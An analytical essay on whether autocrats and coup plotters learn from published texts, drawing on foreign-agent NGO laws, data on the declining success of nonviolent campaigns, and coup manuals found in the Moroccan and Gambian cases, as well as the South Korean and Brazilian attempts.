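Laws on nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) are probably the best material for studying learning between autocrats, because they have dates and published wording. They also spread quickly. Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash (2016) found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries restricted foreign funding for NGOs between 1993 and 2012. They explained this mainly by domestic conditions. Governments were more likely to pass such laws when foreign aid had increased and they had just won a competitive election, presumably because they suspected that some of the money was reaching their opponents.

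Marlies Glasius, Jelmer Schalk and Meta De Lange (2020), in *Illiberal Norm Diffusion*, studied restrictions in nearly a hundred countries from the early 1990s to 2016 and concluded that governments learn from each other, especially from nearby ones. The two studies don't really conflict, since a government may time a law around an election and still model it on a neighbor's.

Governments also had common sources. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, told governments to stop terrorists from moving money through nonprofit organizations. A government that wanted to control its critics could cite this standard, and if two neighbors did so in the same year, one would appear to have copied the other.

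Comparing the wording of laws can rule out some of these explanations. A wave of protest may push five governments to pass a law, but it won't lead them to write the same sentences. Where long passages match and the dates are known, copying is close to certain, as with the shared wording that Hall found in five former Soviet states. Researchers have to allow for standard legal phrases and for a common model that every government used. The method also misses borrowing that drafters reworded.

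Foreign-agent laws can be traced in this way over almost 90 years. The American Foreign Agents Registration Act, which Congress passed in 1938 with Nazi propaganda in mind, covers people who work at the order, request or direction of a foreign principal, such as a government. Russia passed its law in July 2012, after months of protest over the 2011 parliamentary election. It applied to NGOs that received foreign money and took part in loosely defined political activity, and it didn't require proof that anyone abroad was giving orders. Amendments extended it to media outlets in 2017 and to individuals in 2019, and since late 2022 the authorities have been able to list people merely for being under foreign influence. The American act could have been a model for some of this, since it has always covered individuals, and Russian officials presented the media amendment as retaliation after the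 United States made the Russian broadcaster RT's American operation register under it. But the American act doesn't treat foreign influence alone as grounds for registration.

Ukraine's "dictatorship laws" of January 2014 included a foreign-agent label, which parliament repealed within two weeks. Other governments have since kept such labels for longer.

| Law | Main requirement | What happened before or after |
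|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 2017 | NGOs above a funding threshold register and label themselves as foreign-supported | The European Union's top court ruled against it in 2020 |
| Nicaragua, 2020 | People and groups with foreign money register as foreign agents and stay out of domestic politics | Mass protests in 2018 |
| Kyrgyzstan, 2024 | NGOs with foreign money and political activity register as "foreign representatives" | Parliament rejected a similar bill in 2016 |
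| Georgia, 2024 | NGOs and media with more than 20 per cent foreign funding register | The government withdrew a similar bill in 2023 after protests |
| El Salvador, 2025 | Foreign agents register and pay a 30 per cent tax on foreign funds | The government shelved a similar bill in 2021 |

Kyrgyzstan, Georgia and El Salvador had each drafted a law of this kind at least a year before they passed one. Their officials had read the text and wanted to use it, but lacked the power to get it through. Kyrgyzstan passed its law after eight years, because President Sadyr Japarov had by then brought parliament under his control. Comparing only the wording and dates of the final laws would suggest that Russia's example spread slowly, when the idea had already reached all three countries by the time of the earlier bills.

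Georgia then produced an even clearer case of copying. Opponents had called its 2024 law the "Russian law". In April 2025 the ruling party passed a second one, which it presented as a translation of the American act, with the same maximum of five years in prison. A text comparison would show a near-perfect match, closer than any in the Russian case. But the party had been trying to restrict foreign-funded groups since 2023, so the American text can't have given it the idea and probably served mostly as a pretext. Georgia's government also copied the act without the limits on its use in the United States, where prosecutors rarely bring criminal cases under it and independent courts hear the ones they do bring.

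### Texts or events

None of these designs can show whether a government learned from texts or from events. The data record only that a neighbor passed a law, split its army or lost its ruler, and that another government did something afterwards. A deputy minister in Central Asia might have learned of Russia's 2012 law from television, from a Russian colleague at a conference, or from a law professor's article about why it worked so well, and the data would be the same in each case. Matching the wording of laws can show that someone worked from the foreign statute, but not whether anyone read the scholarship on it.

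To isolate the effect of published analysis, a researcher would need something that changed what officials could read without changing the events around them. Translation dates might work. If a study of how regimes contain protest came out in Arabic in 2015 but not in French until 2019, one could compare governments that work in each language during the four years between, when both could observe the same foreign events. But translators and publishers tend to choose books for countries where the subject is already urgent, so the dates wouldn't be fully independent of events.

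The bigger obstacle is the small number of autocracies. Suppose that 10 per cent of them would adopt a measure in some period anyway, and that a published text raises this to 12 per cent. A conventional test would need about 3,800 autocracies in each group to detect the difference reliably, and the world has fewer than 100. If the text raised adoption to 30 per cent, the test would still need about 60 in each group, or 120 in total. So even a perfect natural experiment would probably find no effect unless the text's influence was enormous, and such a result would be weak evidence that texts don't matter.

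## The falling success rate of nonviolent campaigns

If rulers have become better at staying in power, by reading or by watching their neighbors, their opponents should be losing more often, and they are. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, estimates that nonviolent campaigns to bring down a government or win independence succeeded as much as 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s and less than 34 per cent of the time after 2010. Armed rebellions have done even worse. These figures are closer to what rulers care about than the data on laws and armies, since rulers pass laws and divide armies in order to stay in power. But a campaign can fail because of its own weaknesses as well as its opponent's skill, and Chenoweth has emphasized different explanations at different times.

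### What counts as a campaign

In 2006, while finishing a doctorate on terrorism, Chenoweth attended a workshop on civil resistance and suspected that the organizers' favorite cases, such as Serbia and the Philippines, were outliers. Maria Stephan, a political scientist at the workshop, challenged Chenoweth to design a study to test this. After two years the pair had data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). They used the data set, called NAVCO (Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes), for the numbers in their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011).

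A campaign qualifies if at least 1,000 people take part in a connected series of actions to remove the national leadership, expel an occupying power or secede. This excludes the American civil rights movement. A campaign succeeds if it fully achieves its goal within a year of its peak and its own activities had a discernible effect on the result. The Commons Library, an online collection for activists, quotes this definition from the book. India's independence movement counts as only a partial success, because the British took more than a year to leave. Egypt's 2011 uprising counts as a success, though the army was back in power two years later.

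Violent campaigns originally had to involve 1,000 battle deaths to be counted. *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts* (Holmberg, 2023) describes a later threshold of 25 in a year.

For *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth combined NAVCO with a second data set on protest and rebellion and counted 628 campaigns from 1900 to 2019. Of the 565 that had ended, 51 per cent of the nonviolent ones and 26 per cent of the violent ones had succeeded outright. Chenoweth had already reported success rates for the 2010s, before the decade ended, in a newspaper article (Chenoweth and Stephan 2016) and in an interview for Nicholasen's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*.

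| Period | Nonviolent success rate | Violent success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 to 2006 | about 50% | 27% | Nicholasen |
| 2010 to 2015 | 30% | 12% | Chenoweth and Stephan |
| 2010 to 2017 | 33% | 10% | Nicholasen |
| 2010 to 2019 | under 34% | 8% | Chenoweth |

Activists often cite a fall from 52 to 34 per cent, as Wilmot (2021) does. The 52 per cent is close to Chenoweth's long-run averages, so this compares most of a century with one decade. The fall is nearly twice as large from the 1990s peak, but starting from the best decade on record exaggerates any decline. The fairest baseline is probably the period from the 1960s to about 2010, when rates stayed above 40 per cent.

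Chance is unlikely to explain the fall in the success rate. Activists launched 96 nonviolent campaigns between 2010 and 2019, and if these were independent, chance would typically move the rate by about five points. Several of the failures came from the Arab Spring, though, and were not independent of each other, so chance would typically move it by more than that.

No success rate for the 2020s has appeared. Harvard Magazine still gave "below 34 percent" for the years since 2010 and reported that Chenoweth was writing a book with the working title "The End of People Power". A page from the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, which Chenoweth directs, says about 90 per cent of movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. It doesn't explain how the lab counted, and the two figures are hard to reconcile unless the lab's covers a much narrower group of movements.

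Ida Rudolfsen and Marianne Dahl of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, with two colleagues, studied whether mass mobilization made autocracies more likely to become democracies between 1900 and 2019. They found a strong link only from the early 1980s to about 2011, according to Digi24's *De ce protestele masive nu mai aduc democrația*. Before 1980, mass mobilization brought down rulers, but democracies did not usually replace them. After the Arab Spring, mass mobilization no longer made regimes noticeably more likely to fall. The high success rates of the 1990s may therefore need as much explaining as the low ones since. One possible explanation for the high rates is that Eastern European governments shared the shock of losing Soviet support.

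### Smart repression and "The Dictator's Handbook"

Chenoweth and Stephan argue that nonviolent campaigns win by attracting many different kinds of people in large numbers and by persuading soldiers, officials and business owners to stop supporting the regime. In a 2017 article that Waging Nonviolence summarizes, Chenoweth suggested that governments had developed "more politically savvy" responses, and sorted these responses into three groups.

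Some responses keep elites loyal. Governments purge officers they don't trust or bring in foreign forces with no ties to the crowd, as Bahrain did with Saudi troops. In other cases, they infiltrate an opposition movement to divide it or provoke it into violence, which drives away ordinary supporters. The rest strengthen a government's claim to legitimacy, for example by presenting protesters as part of a foreign conspiracy.

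These responses work against the two things that Chenoweth and Stephan found most useful to campaigns, but this does not show that governments read the research and targeted its main variables. Chenoweth drew up the categories of response, and a scholar who thinks that defections decide campaigns will naturally sort repression by its effect on defections. Rulers were also purging unreliable officers long before anyone compiled data on campaigns.

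Repression may not have become smarter either. The article reports that 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 met some lethal violence, compared with 80 per cent from 1900 to 2006. Smart repression is supposed to avoid provoking outrage, so more frequent killing doesn't fit the theory well. Mass killings of nonviolent campaigners did become rarer in the last few years of the data, so governments may have learned to kill fewer people at a time, but better reporting of single deaths would produce the same numbers.

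In their 2016 article, Chenoweth and Stephan wrote that states may now be devoting more resources to preventing mass campaigns, "perhaps following the implications of" *The Dictator's Handbook*. In that 2011 book, the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue that every leader depends on a group of essential supporters. They argue that autocrats last longest when they keep this group small and pay it well, because a rival could promise those supporters any money the autocrat spends on the public.

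Chenoweth and Stephan offered no evidence that any official had read the book, and their "perhaps" suggests they didn't mean to claim that any had. Their phrase can also mean only that rulers behave as the theory predicts. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith built the theory to explain what surviving rulers already do, so it should fit rulers who have never heard of it. The Roman emperor Septimius Severus, for example, reportedly advised his sons on his deathbed in 211 to enrich the soldiers and ignore everyone else. The argument had also been available in academic form since 2003, when the two published *The Logic of Political Survival* with two colleagues.

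The conjecture could be tested if the book recommended something that autocrats weren't already doing, as they were with keeping the army paid. Researchers could then look for governments that adopted the recommendation after 2011, starting with those whose officials read English. The idea has circulated anyway. Levine (2018), in *why autocrats are winning (right now)*, quoted the sentence after an activist trainer had shown a conference the graph of falling success rates. He kept the "perhaps" but added no new evidence.

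### Weaker campaigns, harder targets and changes in counting

In 2020 Chenoweth thought governments might well be learning, but found changes in the campaigns themselves the most compelling explanation for their falling success rate. Campaigns have become smaller. Average peak participation was 2 per cent of the population in the 1980s and 2.7 per cent in the 1990s, but 1.3 per cent after 2010.

Suppose that large campaigns succeed 60 per cent of the time and small ones 30 per cent, and that the way regimes respond does not change over time. In an earlier decade, 60 of every 100 campaigns are large, and in a later decade only 30 are.

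| | Large campaigns | Small campaigns | All campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier decade | 36 of 60 succeed | 12 of 40 succeed | 48 of 100 (48%) |
| Later decade | 18 of 30 succeed | 21 of 70 succeed | 39 of 100 (39%) |

The success rate in the example falls by nine points although no government has changed what it does. With real data, a researcher could apply the 1990s success rate for each size of campaign to the mix of sizes in the 2010s. Any decline beyond what this predicts would have happened among campaigns of the same size and would need another explanation. Changes in campaign size probably don't explain all of the actual decline from the 1990s. At the rates in the example, even a change from all large campaigns to all small ones would lower the success rate by only 30 points, and the actual rate fell by 31.

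However, regimes also influence how large campaigns become. Suppose that in the later decade police kept 30 campaigns small by arresting their organizers early. The table would look the same, but the regimes would be responsible for all nine points. The same difficulty affects most of the other changes Chenoweth describes.

Movements have come to rely on social media, which can bring out huge crowds at short notice but is a poor way to plan, negotiate or keep people involved. They also hold more street demonstrations and fewer strikes, although strikes hurt a government more. Online organizing also helps the police. In 2011 someone in Sudan's security services allegedly advertised a fake protest on Facebook. About 17,000 people said they would come, and security forces arrested some of those who did. Chenoweth told Nicholasen that regimes had basically caught up with any advantage the internet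 once gave activists. Omar al-Bashir, Sudan's president, still fell to a mass movement in 2019, after professional associations stopped cooperating with his government.

Violent flanks, which are groups within a mostly nonviolent movement that fight the police or attack opponents, have become more common too. Between 30 and 35 per cent of nonviolent movements had one from the 1970s until 2010, and more than half did in the 2010s. Campaigns with violent flanks tend to be smaller and to succeed less often. But governments sometimes plant provocateurs, and a movement that is already losing may turn to violence out of frustration, so the violence can be a result of repression or failure as well as a cause.

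Holmberg, a graduate student at Uppsala University, compared campaigns from 1945 to 1999 with those from 2000 to 2013. He found that the later campaigns mobilized fewer people and were worse at exploiting a regime's dependence on its workers, officials and foreign allies. Campaigns would also look worse at this if regimes paid their officials more or found new allies.

The remaining regimes may be harder to overthrow because the brittle ones have already fallen. Belarus, Iran, Russia and Venezuela have each survived repeated challenges. Chenoweth objects that observers call regimes like Bashir's immovable until they fall and weak afterwards. This is a good objection to labels applied in hindsight, but a researcher could measure a regime's strength beforehand, for instance by counting the campaigns it had already survived. More campaigns also now oppose elected leaders who are eroding democracy.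 An elected president can tell protesters to wait for the next vote, which a military ruler usually can't do convincingly.

How campaigns were recorded could account for part of the decline. Protests that would once have gone unreported are now easier to learn about. If the older record is missing small campaigns that failed, the older success rate is too high. Suppose researchers recorded 50 campaigns in the 1990s, of which 32 succeeded, and missed another 15 that all failed. The true success rate would be 49 per cent instead of 64 per cent, and about half of the apparent fall to 34 per cent would disappear.

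Three Acres And Cow's *Who benefits from strong but false claims about the empirical success of nonviolence?* (2025) quotes critics who point out that NAVCO treats campaigns as violent only if they come close to warfare, and doesn't measure riots. That mainly weakens the claim that nonviolence works better than violence. It matters to the falling success rate only if more of the recent "nonviolent" campaigns involved rioting, and the figures on violent flanks suggest that they did. The list of campaigns also varies with the version. The Ash Center's event page *The Breakdown with Erica Chenoweth and Steve Levitsky (Tenth Session)* gives 627 mobilizations from 1900 to 2021, one fewer than Chenoweth counted up to 2019.

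The inclusion rules can also hide successful repression, especially by the governments that have learned the most. *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project* (Chenoweth and Kang), the second source for the 2020 figures, includes only episodes that lasted more than a week. If the police learn to end protests within three days, those protests are left out of the data, and the recorded success rate may even rise.

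The growing popularity of nonviolent campaigns may also have lowered their success rate. If all 96 campaigns of the 2010s had ended and 34 per cent had succeeded, there would have been about 33 successes. The 60 campaigns of the previous decade, at a success rate between 40 and 65 per cent, would have produced between 24 and 39. So the number of successes may hardly have changed while the number of failures roughly doubled. Published research could have contributed to this by encouraging people with little preparation to try, even if no official had read it. Chenoweth doubted that the number of campaigns explained the decline, because armed rebellions have become both rarer and less successful.

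### Whether the timing fits

If governments had responded to *Why Civil Resistance Works* or *The Dictator's Handbook*, success rates should have started to fall after 2011 and kept falling as the lessons spread. They should also have fallen more for nonviolent campaigns than for armed ones, since Chenoweth and Stephan's advice concerns nonviolent campaigns.

The decline started too early to be explained by autocrats learning from published analysis. *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay 2022) dates it from 2001. It also doesn't seem to have deepened, since the success rate was already 30 per cent for the years up to 2015 and was slightly higher by 2019. The comparison is rough because Chenoweth used different versions of the data, but it gives no sign that more regimes were gradually learning how to defeat these campaigns. The low rate before 2016 also counts against another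 explanation that Chenoweth considers, the American retreat from promoting democracy after Donald Trump's election in November 2016.

Some of the decade's best-known crackdowns can't have depended on either book. In March 2011, when a book published that year was at most three months old, Saudi troops entered Bahrain and Syrian forces killed protesters in Deraa. Bozóki's *Dictators and Rebellious Civilians* (2013) reviewed both books together with William Dobson's *The Dictator's Learning Curve* (2012), which already described how autocrats had adapted.

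Older texts fit the timing of the decline better. Sharp wrote *From Dictatorship to Democracy* in 1993, Stephan and Chenoweth published their main finding in a 2008 article, and Iranian prosecutors were citing Sharp's list of methods in 2009. But the success rate peaked in the decade when Sharp's book first circulated, so if governments learned from it, they took a long time.

The decline fits reasonably well with governments having learned from the uprisings themselves. They had seen communist regimes fall in 1989 and Milošević in 2000. Russia and others adopted controls on civic groups after the Orange Revolution, years before the two books appeared. Persuasion's *Green Shoots Amid the Third Wave of Democratic Backsliding* also mentions these controls. If they worked, they should have reduced success rates from the later 2000s onwards, and the lowest rates did come after 2010. But Chenoweth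 describes the 2000s as an impressively effective decade for nonviolent campaigns, so any effect was slow or modest at first.

Neither explanation accounts for the falling success rate of armed rebellions, which dropped from 27 to 8 per cent, a decline of about 70 per cent, while the rate for nonviolent campaigns fell by about a third. Governments may have become stronger against every kind of opponent, for reasons that have little to do with studying protest. The United States and the Soviet Union also stopped arming as many rebels when the Cold War ended around 1991, but armed campaigns had been losing effectiveness since the 1970s. Learning from uprisings probably explains part of the nonviolent decline, though smaller and less organized campaigns could account for much of it. Published strategy research fits the timing of the decline least well.

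### What activists think their opponents read

Some activists think their opponents study them. Wilmot, a trainer and organizer in East Africa, writes that adversaries are learning from each other "and probably from us too". Hastings (2021), an activist and scholar at Portland State University, thinks autocrats have perhaps benefited from the research and training materials that activists publish, and writes that "we have given the entire playbook to them". The summary in Waging Nonviolence warns that studies of how nonviolent resistance works may help governments that want to counter it.

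Neither Hastings nor Wilmot gives an example of a government using a particular text. Hastings's examples suggest that governments learn from experience. He says that Turkey's government disrupted social media and learned that movements built on it have little staying power, which it could have seen for itself when protests faded. Activists know firsthand how police behave towards them and may notice a new tactic before any scholar does, but they are less able to know where the police learned it.

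The evidence that activists use the research is much better. Daniel Hunter, an American trainer, estimated in April 2025 that he and his network had trained 20,000 people since Trump's inauguration that January. He says Chenoweth's findings are essential to his presentations because he first has to persuade people that resistance is possible.

Chenoweth found that campaigns almost always succeed once 3.5 per cent of the population joins a peak event. Many activists treat this as a strict rule, but Chenoweth calls it a rule of thumb and notes that campaigns in Bahrain and Brunei failed after passing that mark. Movements that concentrate on reaching the number may neglect strikes and organization, in which case the research would harm them even if no autocrat read it.

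Hastings still rejects secrecy because it would not build faith in civil resistance. He wants activists to publish new methods faster than dictators can adapt to them. A trainer who commented on the summary in Waging Nonviolence similarly expected each tactic to become less effective as movements copy it and regimes adjust, until somebody invents another. Chenoweth now advises movements to concentrate on business owners and other wavering supporters of a regime, since soldiers have become less likely to defect. Governments can read that advice too, and could respond by watching business owners more closely, though most autocrats already do.

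## Coup plotters, written guides and coup-proofing research

A written guide could be more useful to coup plotters than to a police ministry trying to defeat a protest movement. The ministry can consult its own files and its colleagues in friendly governments, while plotters work in small groups, can't openly ask for advice and usually get only one attempt. Several guides are on sale, and plotters in at least two failed coups, in Morocco and the Gambia, reportedly had copies.

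### A book in General Oufkir's study

Edward Luttwak, later a well-known military strategist, published *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* in 1968. On August 16, 1972, Moroccan fighter jets fired on the airliner bringing King Hassan II home from France. The king survived, and General Mohamed Oufkir, the defense minister, died within hours. The government came to blame Oufkir for the attack. Luttwak says an annotated copy of his handbook turned up in Oufkir's study.

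The source for this story is Luttwak, who wasn't there and whose book sales can only benefit from it. Anyone who searched the study presumably answered to the king, and no outsider could check what they found. Even the cause of Oufkir's death is disputed. Hoffman, a US State Department analyst, called it suicide in *Intelligence Note RAAN-36 Prepared in the Bureau of Intelligence and Research*, but Oufkir's daughter later wrote that she had seen several bullet wounds in his body. Hoffman also reported that Moroccan officials were hinting at American involvement because the pilots had flown from Kenitra, a base with an American presence. A Western coup manual from the general's desk would have helped their case, but they are not known to have produced one. This counts slightly against Luttwak's account, though the palace may have had other reasons for silence.

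If the account is true, Oufkir read the book with some care, so the case passes the attention step. He probably didn't need the book, because he had run Morocco's interior ministry and, in July 1971, had put down a coup attempt by other officers who attacked the king's birthday party. The pilots took part because of the position he held.

The publisher's description of the revised edition of Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (2016) says the original "inspired anti-coup precautions around the world", but names no government that took any. Charles Glass, a reviewer quoted in the description, suggests that the handbook has stayed in print because it's a good read. Most people who own it have surely never plotted a coup. The French defense ministry's library catalog lists translations of both Luttwak's *Coup d'état, mode d'emploi* (1996) and an older guide, Malaparte's *Technique du coup d'état* (1992),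 as one would expect of a military library.

### Malaparte's famous readers

Curzio Malaparte, an Italian journalist and early supporter of Fascism, published his book on the technique of the coup in Paris in 1931. According to the blurb of an Italian edition, *Tecnica del colpo di Stato* (2011), Leon Trotsky commented on the book at once, the Nazis burned it in Leipzig, and it led to Malaparte's arrest. None of these claims describes a reader learning from the book how to take power.

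Trotsky helped lead the Bolshevik seizure of power in 1917, one of the main subjects of Malaparte's book. In a 1932 lecture in Copenhagen, he ridiculed Malaparte for treating insurrection as a technique that works under any political conditions. The Nazis burned the book, but that is poor evidence that anyone studied it. They had a simpler reason to dislike it, since it calls Mussolini virile and treats Hitler as his effeminate sidekick (De Diego 2017).

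Accounts of what Mussolini knew about the book conflict. According to Bernardini (2012), Malaparte wrote it in Turin at the end of 1930, while he was editor of the newspaper *La Stampa*, and had a trusted friend carry it to Paris because he expected Mussolini to react badly. De Diego writes that Malaparte went to Mussolini's office to consult him about the French publication and hoped for an ambassador's post. The police arrested Malaparte only in 1933, after he had quarreled with the Fascist leader Italo Balbo, so the book may not have been the main cause. Mussolini had come to power in 1922, and the book described what he and Trotsky had already done, so neither had anything to learn from it about those events.

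### The Gambian plot of 2014

The best-documented discovery of a written guide among coup plotters followed a failed attempt to overthrow Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled the Gambia since a coup in 1994. The plotters were mostly exiles in the United States, and several had served in the American or Gambian military. Before dawn on December 30, 2014, eight of them attacked the presidential compound. The guards fired back, and the survivors fled. *How a reviled African ruler survived a coup*, a Washington Post story reposted by The Fatu Network, reports that FBI agents found a copy of *How to Stage a Military Coup: From Planning to Execution* at one defendant's house.

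An Atlantic article on the website of the Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, identifies the book's owner as Alagie Barrow, a former Tennessee National Guard officer. The find is more interesting because Barrow was one of the operational plan's three main authors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third Defendant Charged with Violating the Neutrality Act*. Neither that announcement nor the earlier affidavit by FBI agent Marshall, in *Criminal Complaint*, mentions the book. The affidavit covers searches of two other plotters' premises, where agents found rifle manuals, satellite images in a folder marked "top secret", a budget and a charter for the country's future. The evidence for the book therefore comes from press reports, which are consistent with each other and quite believable.

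It is harder to tell whether Barrow took anything from the guide. Lamin Sanneh, the plot's military leader, had commanded Jammeh's own guard and had studied at Sandhurst, the British military academy, and at the National Defense University in Washington. The Atlantic article describes his six-page strategy paper, which had a flowchart of "ways", "means" and "ends", the standard vocabulary of American staff colleges. The plan's form seems to come from his professional education, and much of its detail from his old job. The guide warns about betrayal, but the strategy paper assumed there would be no leaks, so if Barrow read the warning, it had no visible effect on the plan.

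Similar titles are equally unreliable evidence that plotters drew on a particular book. The charter found in the home of Cherno Njie, the businessman who financed the plot and expected to become interim president, was called "Gambia Reborn: a Charter for Transition from Dictatorship to Democracy and Development". It shares a phrase with the title of Gene Sharp's best-known book, "From Dictatorship to Democracy", but the phrase is common, and Sharp's book advises against coups.

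The plotters also sometimes acted against what they had read and written. Papa Faal, a US veteran who joined the plot in August 2014, had published a memoir the year before about Gambia's failed 1981 coup, during which gunmen held his family hostage. He argued in it that coups lead to future conflict, but later decided that peaceful methods had been exhausted.

Jammeh's own coup, 20 years earlier, took much less preparation. By some accounts the junior officers behind it began planning only the night before, while the 2014 group had spreadsheets, code names, a budget of about $221,000 and a manual. Texas Standard, a radio program, calls the two plans nearly identical, but in 1994 the officers were serving soldiers, the president took refuge on an American warship, and his guards left the State House before the officers arrived.

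### Why the books turn up with losers

Police searches turn up coup manuals in the homes of people whose coups failed, but they miss plotters who succeeded and took control of the police. These finds therefore don't show that people who buy the manuals are amateurs, though an NPR host remarked in a 2015 interview that owning the book "doesn't speak to them being pros".

Suppose half of 100 coup plots succeed, one in five groups of plotters owns a guide regardless of the outcome, and investigators search 40 of the 50 failed groups.

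| | Plots | Groups with a guide | Groups searched | Guides found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed | 50 | 10 | 40 | 8 |

All eight guides were found with failed groups, although the guides made no difference to the outcome. The table's last column would be the same if successful groups had owned 30 guides instead of ten. So the finds can't show whether manuals help plotters, hurt them or have no effect. Reporting is also selective, because a manual with a lurid title makes a better story than a staff-college textbook or a borrowed army regulation.

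Evidence about plotters who succeeded has to come from other sources, such as memoirs, former colleagues and the archives of coup leaders who later fell. Jammeh was one of those who succeeded, and Essa Bokarr Sey, who shared a barracks with him for three years, told the Atlantic's reporter that Jammeh used to read Marx in his free time.

If Luttwak's handbook was useful to plotters, it might have raised the success rate of coups after it came out in 1968. The dataset that most researchers use, compiled by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, records 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227, just under half, succeeded. There is no sign of a rise after 1968. The success rate stayed at around half into the 1970s, then fell in the 1980s and 1990s.

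This is very weak evidence that the handbook was useless. If one group of plotters in ten had used it, and it had raised their chances from 50 to 60 per cent, the overall success rate would have risen by one point. With 457 attempts divided between two periods, chance alone would typically move the difference between them by about five points. Other things also changed after 1968, as rulers gained more experience of coups and more of them set up rival forces to guard against one. The handbook could have helped both sides, or persuaded weak plotters to try and careful ones to give up. The data leave out anyone who gave up after reading it, and most groups that the police arrested before they could act.

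### What soldiers expect

A coup manual's usefulness depends on what makes coups succeed. Naunihal Singh, the skeptic about coup contagion, studied this in *Seizing Power* (2014), using data on coup attempts around the world and about 300 hours of interviews with people who had taken part in attempts in Ghana. He argues that a coup is mainly a coordination game, rather than the more familiar picture of a battle that the stronger force wins or an election within the army that the more popular side wins. Most soldiers want to avoid a civil war and to avoid ending up on the losing side, so they do what they expect other soldiers to do.

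Suppose a battalion commander would lose 10 units of whatever he values by ending up on the losing side of a coup, and would gain 2 units by supporting the president, whom he likes. If he thinks the plotters will win with probability $p$, he expects to lose $10(1-p)$ by joining them and $10p - 2$ by staying loyal, so he joins if $p$ is above 0.6. A commander who dislikes the president just as much joins if $p$ is above 0.4. Both join if they think the plotters have a 70 per cent chance, and both stay loyal if they put it at 30 per cent. Their opinion of the president changes what they do only when they expect a close contest, with $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

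Sanneh's plan relied on soldiers being unhappy with Jammeh. He told his group that 160 Gambian soldiers would join them, and according to Marshall's affidavit, the plotters thought the guards would drop their weapons because nobody wanted to die for Jammeh. Banka Manneh, who raised money for the plot, later said Sanneh had convinced himself that soldiers were so tired of Jammeh that they would gladly change sides. Perhaps many were tired of him, but a guard who saw a handful of men at the gate had little reason to think the attackers would win. A captain who was supposed to help had already stopped answering Sanneh's calls.

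The coup may have failed for other reasons. American officials had warned a neighboring country about Sanneh's travel, and the Washington Post's sources say the guards were waiting. But a survivor, Bai Lowe, told the Atlantic's reporter that everyone at the State House seemed surprised. If the guards did ambush the attackers, the coup would probably have failed whatever the soldiers thought of its chances.

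In Singh's data, roughly two-thirds of coup attempts by the most senior officers succeeded, against fewer than a third of those from the lowest ranks. Generals can make their success look certain because other soldiers already expect people to obey them. A manual can't give anyone that authority, so it is probably least useful to the outsiders who are most likely to want one. It could be more useful to a mid-ranking officer, who has troops but can't be sure that others will follow. But he would still have to convince people who are trying to guess what everyone else will do, and some of them may know the same manual.

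One weakness of the theory is that researchers learn about expectations mostly from interviews after a coup attempt. People who stayed with the winning side may remember having known all along that it would win. Singh reduces this problem by comparing several attempts in one country, including failures, but he can't eliminate it.

*Seizing Power* came out in the same year as the Gambian attack. If Barrow and Sanneh had read it, the most sensible conclusion would have been to stay in America. Published research on coups can prevent them by discouraging plotters, but this effect is almost impossible to observe. Mustapha Faal, a former captain in the group, decided against taking part without the book's help. He told Sanneh that he wasn't there to commit suicide, and left the day before the attack.

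Few other people were reading Singh's book either. Lawfare, an American website on national security law, passed over it in 2014 because hardly anyone was interested in coups, then recommended it within a day of the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016. Its editors behaved much as Weyland would predict, turning to the scholarship once a vivid event made it seem urgent.

### South Korea and Brazil

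Leaders who try to exceed their powers from within government already have staff, lawyers, archives and people who obey them. Court records from two recent attempts show what kinds of text such leaders use.

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, which the opposition controlled. A decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Lawmakers got into the building anyway and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, and in February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection.

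The planners drew on earlier decrees. Kim Yong-hyun, the defense minister, testified that he had drafted the text himself. Yoon's lawyers told the Constitutional Court that Kim had mistakenly copied wording from a time when presidents could dissolve the Assembly, a power that South Korea's 1987 constitution removed. Kim's side denied any mistake. Yoon had a motive to blame his minister, but both accounts presuppose that officials drafting such a decree start from an old one. In November 2024 the military's counterintelligence command had also prepared a reference paper on past cases of martial law and the Assembly's power to end it. An opposition lawmaker later made the paper public.

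None of this required scholarship on coups, and the Constitutional Court's findings concern orders, decrees and troop movements. The court found that martial law ended quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. That fits Singh's theory fairly well. Soldiers could see crowds and lawmakers opposing them, and few could have been sure the president would still be in charge in the morning.

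Published information may have helped Yoon's opponents more. In 2018 the government released a martial-law plan that military intelligence officers had drawn up in 2017, which included ideas for stopping the Assembly from voting to end martial law. The plan gave opposition politicians reason to know how much that vote mattered, though they could also have learned this from the constitution, which requires the president to comply with it. Some of them had warned for months that Yoon might declare martial law. A 2023 film about the country's 1979 coup had also sold about 13 million tickets, so the danger was vivid to many people who had never seen a planning document.

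After Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election in October 2022, he and his military commanders discussed emergency decrees that would have kept him in power. Police found one draft decree at the home of his former justice minister. The commanders of the army and the air force testified that they had refused to support him. In September 2025, a Supreme Court panel convicted him by four votes to one and sentenced him to more than 27 years.

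Legal commentary played a clearer part in Brazil than in South Korea. Article 142 of Brazil's constitution lets any of the three branches of government call on the armed forces to protect law and order. Ives Gandra Martins, a prominent constitutional lawyer, had long argued that this allows the armed forces to settle a conflict between the branches. On the phone of Mauro Cid, Bolsonaro's aide-de-camp, police found Martins's answers to questions that an army major had sent him in 2017. Police also found a planning outline called "Operation 142" at the headquarters of Bolsonaro's party. Martins said he had never defended a coup. In 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the military has no power to arbitrate between the branches.

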